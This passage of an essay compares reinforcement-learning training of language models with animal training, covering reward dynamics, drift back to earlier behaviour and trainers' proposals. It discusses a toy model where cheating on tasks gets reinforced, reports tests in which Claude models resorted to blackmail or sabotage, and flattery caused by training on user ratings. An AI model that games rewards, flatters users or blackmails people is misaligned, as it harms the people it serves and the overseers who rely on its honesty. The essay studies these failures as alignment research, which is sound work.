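Suppose the program can try to solve a task honestly, cheat, or fail. Honest attempts earn 0.8 on average because the program can solve only four tasks in five. Cheating always works and earns 1, and failure earns 0. The table shows the changes in score at two points in training, with *η* set to 1.

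| Action | Reward | Early probability | Early change in score | Later probability | Later change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.8 | 0.60 | +0.162 | 0.94 | −0.002 |
| Cheat | 1 | 0.05 | +0.024 | 0.05 | +0.010 |
| Failure | 0 | 0.35 | −0.186 | 0.01 | −0.008 |

Early on, the average reward is 0.53. Cheating has a larger advantage (0.47) than the honest solution (0.27), but the honest solution is twelve times as common, so its score grows about seven times as fast. The probability of cheating dips slightly at first because the honest solution gains so much of the probability lost by failed attempts.

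By the later point, the average reward has reached 0.802, just above what the honest solution earns. The honest solution's advantage is now negative, so its score starts to fall while the cheat's score keeps rising. With these rewards, this happens once failure is less than a quarter as common as cheating.

Behaviour therefore follows early habits at first and reward later. The pigs changed in the opposite direction, performing the rewarded behaviour first and then reverting to an older one. In the toy model, an old habit cannot return if it reduces reward, because any action that earns less reward than average loses score.

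*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves two general results for an exact, continuous version of this rule. The probability of every action that earns less than the maximum reward eventually shrinks toward zero. Among actions tied for the maximum, the one that starts out more common keeps extending its lead. For example, if two actions both earn 1 and start at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and failure makes up the rest, the first action's score initially grows three times as fast as the second's. An early habit can therefore crowd out an equally good alternative, but unlike instinctive drift, this doesn't reduce the learner's reward.

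Actual training uses sampled answers, so luck also matters. If each answer has a 5 per cent chance of cheating, a group of eight contains no cheating about two times in three, and the update then does not reinforce cheating. In Geodesic's simulations with small groups and large steps, runs from the same starting point ended in different places. Some learned to cheat from starting points where the exact rule would still have favoured honesty after the same number of updates. Geodesic offers the model as an aid to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

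Geodesic also proposes a direct test. Developers could first teach a model a habit that doesn't affect reward, such as calling bugs in code "goblins", and vary the proportion of answers that show it. They could then train the model with reward and measure how much of the habit remains.

### While the reward continues

A similar rule predicts some real training runs fairly well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company forecast what reward would do to Beam, its first language model with public weights. Let *π* be the share of answers that show some behaviour. Let *g* be how much better those answers score than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group of answers. The logarithm of the behaviour's odds, *L*, then changes at the rate

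d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2*κη* *g* *π*(1 − *π*)

The constant *κη* describes the speed of training, and Reflection AI fitted it on a single run. Behaviour becomes more common if it raises reward, becomes less common if it lowers reward, and stays about as common if it makes no difference. This last case does not contradict the growth of habits in Geodesic's model, which depends on a worse action losing probability. If a trait is equally common in good and bad answers, it does not become more common when the bad answers disappear.

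Reflection AI estimated *π* and *g* from a few dozen groups of answers before reward training began. From these estimates, the equation predicted whether misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A companion equation predicted gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler forecast, based only on the best result the starting model could achieve in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46.

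Neither equation includes a term for a pull towards earlier behaviour. A correlation of 0.79 leaves about 38 per cent of the variation unexplained, so one could still exist. But Beam produced over 100 million answers during its four weeks of main reward training, and its capabilities kept improving with no sign of a plateau. A general drift like the pigs' should have lowered its overall scores, although a decline on a few tasks might not show up in them.

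Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, had more control over what their models learned first, because they pretrained small models from scratch. The pretraining data included worked mathematics solutions in different, recognisable formats. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to school mathematics problems. One model began by writing 62 per cent of its solutions in one format and 28 per cent in another. Before it had gone through the training problems once, reward had shifted it mainly to the less common format, which was more accurate.

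When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the more common format in pretraining, the result reversed. The model at first used the two formats in similar proportions, and the rarer one was again more accurate, but it ended up writing almost entirely in the more common one. Its accuracy fell during the switch and again near the end of training.

Of the results in these experiments, this one looks most like instinctive drift, because a heavily practised format took over while correct answers still earned reward. A simpler explanation may be that this format earned more reward in training even though it did worse on the test. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on test problems, but the reward came from training problems, and the pretraining solutions had been generated partly from those training problems. After eight passes over the solutions, the model could have memorised some of the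 answers. A record of the training reward for each format would help settle this. In most of their runs, the most accurate format took over.

A pattern can also become more common under reward without being a strengthened habit. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that began with more than one way of reasoning and were then trained on different mixtures of two kinds of problem. After training, the share of answers that used forward reasoning closely matched the share of problems that suited it, whether that was 50, 75 or 90 per cent. The models had learned to fit the method to the problem, so they used forward reasoning more often when it suited more of the problems.

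Reward can make an earlier behaviour reappear on questions where it was never rewarded. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to respond as one of two characters, using two sets of questions that were identical except for their labels, A and B. "Alice" answered A questions and refused B questions, and "Bob" did the reverse. At first the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions but fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions, which Alice refuses.

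The reward had selected Alice, and the refusals were part of that character. An observer who saw only the refusals might mistake them for a return to an old habit. The experimenters had built the connection between Alice and the refusals on purpose, so the result shows that reward can act in this way, but not how often it does.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Nothing in these rules limits how far a model can move from its starting point, but the penalty that developers often add does. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*, the best policy under such a penalty is

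*π*\*(*y*) ∝ *π*ref(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

Here *π*ref(*y*) is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. The formula has the same form as the one for Moskovitz and colleagues' agent with habits. The table shows how often the best policy chooses the wanted act when that act earns 1 and everything else earns 0.

| Strength of the penalty (*β*) | Wanted act starts at 10% | Wanted act starts at 0.1% |
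|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 13% |
| 0.05 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The penalty for departing from the starting model has a lasting effect. With *β* at 1, a model that starts out performing the wanted act in 10 per cent of its answers will still do something else in 77 per cent of them, however long training continues. A weaker penalty has little lasting effect unless the wanted act was very rare to begin with.

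This pull differs from the Pavlovian push in the model of Dayan and colleagues, as one can see from the logarithm of the wanted act's odds:

With the penalty: log(starting odds) + (difference in reward)/*β*

With the push: *μ*(1 − *w*)(difference in learned value) − *μwv*

The starting odds never change, but the push, *μwv*, grows with the predicted reward *v*. Doubling every reward therefore raises the probability of the wanted act from 23 to 45 per cent under a penalty with *β* at 1, but lowers it from 38 to about 34 per cent in the Pavlovian model with *w* at 0.8 and *μ* at 5. The Brelands' pigs rooted more when they were hungrier, and so presumably valued food more, which fits the push better than the penalty.

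The penalty does not produce a late decline, either. While the reward stays the same, training moves the model towards the best trade-off between reward and penalty and does not then push it back towards the starting model. The starting model has also usually had some supervised training, so keeping the model close to it may keep the model some distance from what it learned first.

Many recent training recipes have no such penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among those without one. In a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

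Even without a penalty, reward training tends to keep a model close to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either reward training or supervised fine-tuning to train a language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. As the reward-trained models improved at the new task, their performance on unrelated older tasks hardly changed. The supervised models did about as well on the new task but lost more of their old abilities.

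Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. Reward training adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, whereas supervised training can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have given. The model's distance from its starting point, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, and 71 per cent in the language models. Supervised training on labels chosen to keep the digit model as close as possible to its starting point caused even less forgetting than reward training did. Reward training therefore protects old abilities only because it usually changes the model less.

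Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, found the same contrast in safety, truthfulness and other traits. They trained four models on mathematics or programming and measured fifteen aspects of behaviour, which shifted by an average of 1.53 percentage points after reward training and 4.96 after supervised training. For two of the models, adding a penalty to the supervised training reduced the average shift from 4.68 points to 2.29 at the strongest setting. The penalty pulls a model back towards its starting point whichever way it has moved, so it undid improvements as well as damage.

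These results show that old behaviour persists under reward, but they don't show that it returns. They also mean that a rewarded model can often still produce its earlier behaviour easily, and later training may bring it back.

### After the reward stops or changes

Most of the evidence that language models go back to earlier behaviour comes from experiments in which the training changes. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, such as safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more examples of the first kind performed better at first but lost the behaviour faster. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pretrained state.

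The initial drop was faster in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of a model pretrained on more data (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). Ji and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a compressor of all its training data. Their theory predicts that when the model is trained on new data, its fit to each earlier data set worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that set. If the pretraining data were a thousand times as large as the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data would worsen roughly a thousand times as much. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the theory over the whole course of pretraining and fine-tuning.

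In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning. They trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The losses were 0.159 and 0.202 in one comparison, but 0.1719 and 0.1721 in another. An earlier version's answers might also be easier to predict, which would lower the loss by itself, so this experiment is weaker evidence of a pull towards pretraining than the first.

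Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduce the return to earlier behaviour but explain it differently. Their models lost safe behaviour quickly when trained on unsafe answers, and models that had learned to misbehave lost that behaviour just as quickly when trained on harmless ones. The speed of the return did not depend on how long the initial training had lasted, which is hard to reconcile with Ji and colleagues' finding that more initial training made the later loss faster.

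Huang and colleagues attribute part of the return to the way supervised training works. Each update raises the probability of the words in the example and lowers the probability of other words in proportion to how likely the model is to produce them. The effect is therefore strongest for a model that nearly always gives safe answers in the same few words. In the simplest case, where almost all answers are safe, the strength of the pull away from safety is the sum of the squared probabilities of the different safe answers. That sum is 1 if there is only one safe answer and 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, if there are ten equally likely ones.

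Their experiments fit this prediction. Models that had learned safety from a fixed template lost it faster than models that had learned from varied answers, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The formula for the pull depends only on the model's current outputs and has no term for pretraining. If the formula is right, a model can return to its old behaviour without any lasting force toward it.

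The return was also incomplete. Huang and colleagues chose models whose behaviour had gone back to about its original level, then repeated the first training. Models whose first training had lasted longer relearned faster, whether they had learned safe behaviour or misbehaviour. Two models could therefore behave alike even though one still carried a trace of what it had learned. Ji and colleagues' theory does not predict such a trace.

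A simpler possibility is that further training damages what fine-tuning added, leaving the pretrained behaviour. A reader suggested this in a comment on an essay by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, who asked whether repeated changes to an AI system would gradually make it misaligned. In their small, inconclusive test, one model hardly changed and another became more misaligned, then less so. They think their hypothesis is probably false for current language models.

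Elcock and colleagues' results suggest that further training does not always move a model in the same direction. Of the 60 averages they calculated after supervised training, 28 had improved and 30 had got worse. However, they compared each model with its already aligned version, not the purely pretrained one, so they did not measure whether it had moved back towards pretraining.

All the experiments on elasticity and rebound used supervised training in both stages. They show what happens when developers replace one set of examples with another, but the pigs' training didn't change in this way. A closer test would be to train a model with reward until its performance levelled off, then make two copies. One would continue with the same tasks and reward, while the other would train on unrelated text. Under the policy-gradient rule, the first copy should keep the rewarded behaviour. Huang and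 colleagues' results suggest that the second might lose it. The first copy's behaviour would resemble the pigs' if it went back to a pretrained habit and its training reward fell.

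## Advice for AI training taken from animal training

Animal trainers have long dealt with animals that lose a trained behavior or learn a different one from what was intended. At Alex Turner's suggestion, a neuroscientist with twenty years' experience of training rats and mice wrote *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, an essay with six proposals for fine-tuning language models. The neuroscientist is not an AI researcher and offers the proposals as ideas to test. Experiments from 2026 are relevant to most of them.

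### Starting early

Newly weaned rats learn arbitrary perceptual tasks quickly and reliably, while adults learn them slowly and often fail. One neuroscientist suspects that mammals' brains change most easily while the animals depend on their parents, which helps them retain what their parents teach. Developers should therefore begin rewarding good behaviour as soon as a model shows any, keep rewarding it throughout training, and make later changes more slowly.

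Reward training can improve a model very early in pretraining, at least in mathematics. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on 50 billion tokens and applied reward training to versions saved along the way. Reward training raised the accuracy of the version saved after 4 billion tokens from about 2 to about 18 per cent on school mathematics problems, although some runs from such early versions failed to improve.

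Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) came closer to the proposal in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. They had a stronger model judge possible continuations of pretraining documents and rewarded the better ones. Safety improved by 14 per cent over ordinary pretraining in a model trained this way from scratch. At first the model learned mainly from the original text and the stronger model's rewrites, because its own continuations were worse. The comparison does not show whether the effects of early reward last longer than those of the same reward given later.

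Experiments that vary the timing have used text instead of reward, and they don't clearly favour the earliest start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added refusals and rewritten versions of harmful passages from the beginning of pretraining, or after 20 or 60 per cent of it. In ordinary use, the models given this material later were generally safer, even though they had seen less of it. An immediate start was best only when a search procedure used warning labels learned in pretraining to discard risky continuations.

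In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data cut the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the share was 13.2 per cent if the documents had been added throughout pretraining and 15.2 per cent if they had been added only in the last 1 per cent of it. Adding them only at the end used about a tenth as much of this text.

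Anthropic and OpenAI have reported different results on whether such lessons survive reward training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic models on documents about the character the company wants Claude to have, and the benefits persisted through later reward training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a model the size of o4-mini. The effects of stories about AI tended to disappear after reasoning training, and in realistic chat tests, stories about badly behaved AI helped about as much as stories about well-behaved AI. The difference may be partly because Anthropic's later training rewarded harmlessness, which reinforced what the documents taught, while OpenAI's included no safety training.

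The biological reason for starting early, a childhood period of easy learning, does not apply to a neural network, because developers choose how fast a network learns and can speed it up again at any stage. *Alignment Pretraining* did this for the last part of pretraining. If early lessons do last longer in language models, there must be another cause.

### Marking and correcting single steps

A dog that gets a treat several seconds after sitting may not know which of its actions earned it. Trainers therefore click the moment the dog sits. The neuroscientist uses a beep with rats, and finds that the food can come intermittently as long as the beep is reliable. For a language model, the proposal is to mark the point in its reasoning where it began to go right or wrong. GRPO instead gives every token in an answer the same credit.

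Developers already have a method for this, which is to score each step of the reasoning. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites evidence that this improves reasoning more than scoring only the final answer, particularly in mathematics. But the scores usually come from another model, which *VeriGate* (2026) warns can be biased and open to reward hacking. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), feedback on steps can also make training unstable and the reasoning needlessly long.

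Step scoring may cause trouble because a score works differently from a click. A click brings the dog no extra food, but in the basic form of step scoring that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets out, the model's reward is the sum of its step scores, so it can gain by writing more steps that score well. This repeats the mistake Marklund and colleagues analysed, of rewarding means as if they were ends. Using the step scores only to divide the credit for the final answer among the steps would be closer to clicker training.

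Another problem with punishment is that an animal may learn that its response was wrong without learning what would have been right. After a rat picks the wrong door, the neuroscientist shows it which door hid the food and immediately repeats the trial. Similarly, a model could try again from just before its mistake, or a person could choose a better continuation from the model's own likely alternatives.

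*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on mathematics. A model compared its failed solution with a correct one, found its first wrong step and wrote a replacement for that step alone. The researchers then had it continue from different points on 334 problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts.

| Where the model continued from | Correct answers | Problems solved at least once |
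|---|---|---|
| After its own wrong step | 0.07% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.07% | 31 |
| After the corrected step | 1.56% | 80 |

A second try alone made no difference, but a single corrected step raised the success rate 22-fold. When the model had to write its correction without seeing a correct solution, the success rate was only 0.17 per cent. Yang and colleagues then trained the model to imitate its corrections and gave it ordinary reward training afterwards, and its accuracy on a test of Olympiad-level problems rose by nearly 14 per cent. This is good evidence for finding the error and showing the right step together. The method is harder to apply to questions of conduct, which seldom come with a reference solution.

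Training an AI to behave well has worked better when the examples explain the right response than when they only show it. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would resort to blackmail or sabotage to reach a goal. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Rat trainers can't use this method, because they can't explain to a rat why one door is better than another.

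### Varying and contrasting cues

A dog that learns to sit in a class at the park may not sit at home, because it took the park to be part of the command. Trainers prevent this by practicing the command in different places, with different people and distractions. The neuroscientist likewise recommends varying the prompts and settings used to train AI, including some deliberately misleading cues, and keeping training conditions as close as possible to real use. Varying the coin's position during training helped prevent the same kind of mistake in Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agents.

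Anthropic found a similar gap in its own training. Nearly all the harmlessness training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues largely blame this for the model's misconduct as an agent. When they added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the same user requests, misconduct fell somewhat faster during training, even though the tools didn't help with the requests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a related failure, in which fine-tuning meant to repair misaligned models worked only in chat-like settings.

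Trainers also add temptations, such as a cat walking past a dog that has been told to stay. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) reports that the gains from rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios persisted under adversarial pressure.

Training data did not need to resemble the tests as closely as a dog trainer might expect. Kutasov and colleagues' most efficient data were conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these reduced misconduct about as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests, and improved behaviour more on a broader assessment.

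An animal can also respond to too many cues. A bird that falls ill after eating a monarch butterfly may avoid all insects. The remedy is to present two very similar cues in the same session, before the animal has practised the response too much, and reward the response to only one of them. The neuroscientist calls the application to AI self-evident but doesn't describe a procedure.

An experiment with language models shows how much effect a few contrasting cases can have. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on documents they read beforehand. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust this effect is. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages. The models first read 190 million tokens of documents that favoured either a charter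 of fair rules or maximum profit, and were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice.

When the principles later conflicted, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. Baines and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples replaced by cases in which the principles conflicted and profit took priority. The model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. Cases that separate two possible lessons can outweigh a far larger body of text, which can help or harm training. The experiment did not compare closely matched pairs with other contrasting cases, so it did not test the trainer's specific advice.

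### Keeping the behaviour after training

The last proposal concerns extinction, the decline of a learned response when reward stops. A puppy that has learned not to jump up at people will start again if nobody at home enforces the rule. Rewarding the opposite behaviour can be worse. A dog that steals a whole turkey once may forget years of dinner-table training. The neuroscientist therefore wants developers to continue alignment training after they release a model.

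The essay's first version assumed that released models keep learning from each user. It was corrected after readers pointed out that developers generally freeze a model's weights at release. A model with frozen weights cannot lose a behaviour through lack of reward, so the danger comes from further training.

For models that keep learning after release, the neuroscientist suggests making each adjustable weight the sum of three parts. The first stays as it was at release, the second adapts quickly to the user but soon fades, and the third changes and fades slowly. The model could then adapt to a user for a day without keeping the change. The essay reports no test of this design.

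Continued training helps only if the people giving the rewards want what the developers want. The neuroscientist suggests letting users collectively rate a model's conduct. But OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and a forum post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, blames this for flattery so excessive that the company withdrew an update.

The word "extinction" also suggests that animals lose more than they do. An extinguished response often returns after a rest or in a different place, so the animal must have kept much of what it first learned. Extinction is largely new learning that suppresses the old. Baines and colleagues' model resembles such an animal, because after switching to profit it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

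In that case, the reason is partly that Baines and colleagues used LoRA for the last stage of fine-tuning, which leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Removing the added weights would restore the earlier model exactly. Fine-tuning that changes the original weights doesn't guarantee that the earlier model can be recovered, although the faster relearning in Huang and colleagues' models suggests that it can also leave traces of earlier training.

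### Starting from what the learner already does

All six proposals come from operant conditioning and concern cues, responses and their consequences. The essay mentions that innate behaviour is hard to override, but not that food itself can trigger it. It also treats a signal of reward only as a tool, although a beep before food might attract the animal as a lever does. Using a sound probably helps avoid this, since a beep gives the animal nothing to approach or gnaw.

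The Brelands' experience suggests finding out what a learner already tends to do before training it, and changing the task if it triggers an unwanted tendency, as they did when they turned the chickens' scratching into a dance. An AI developer can likewise sample a model's answers before rewarding any. Bansal and colleagues found that the more problems a model could solve in several attempts before reward training, the better it generally did afterwards. Reflection AI used similar samples to forecast which misbehaviours would grow.

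Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude's misconduct to a tendency of this kind. They think the model took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters often do in fiction. In one sabotage test, it behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The Brelands would have responded by changing the scenario. Anthropic instead changed the tendency by training the model on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's character, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. No trainer could have done this with the Brelands' pigs, because their tendencies were inherited.

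AI developers have other advantages over animal trainers. They can copy a model, train each copy differently and return to an earlier version if the results are bad. They can also examine a model's internal activity. Sam and colleagues found that starting safety training earlier made it easier to use this activity to tell safe text from harmful text. Models trained this way were not always the safest in ordinary use, though, so developers still have to test behaviour.

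The neuroscientist recommends repeating a failed trial and expects this to change mainly the weights responsible for the error. That case is weaker for standard training, which calculates a change for every weight it is allowed to adjust, including many that serve other behaviours. Going back to the point of error narrows down which words are penalised, but training still changes weights that did not cause the mistake.

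### Breeding as a rival comparison

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI training to natural selection. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, yet people use contraception, so training may likewise fail to instil the goal it selects for. One reply is that selective breeding is a better comparison, because breeders choose both the animals' living conditions and the traits to select for. On this view, dogs are a fairer test than people, and most breeds rarely attack humans unprovoked.

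AI developers resemble breeders in having powers that an animal trainer lacks. A developer decides what earns reward, while a trainer has to work with whatever the animal already finds rewarding. Developers can also change a model's starting tendencies, as breeders change inborn ones and as Anthropic did with its stories.

The comparison with breeding is weaker as an account of how learning happens. A breeder waits for useful variation to appear and then selects whole animals. Gradient-based training uses each batch of examples to calculate which way to adjust each weight, and it can target a single step of reasoning, as Yang and colleagues' method does. In that respect, it is closer to an animal learning during its lifetime.

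Breeding also has side effects. Flagel and colleagues' two lines of rats were bred only for their activity levels, but one line also turned out to be sign-trackers and the other goal-trackers.
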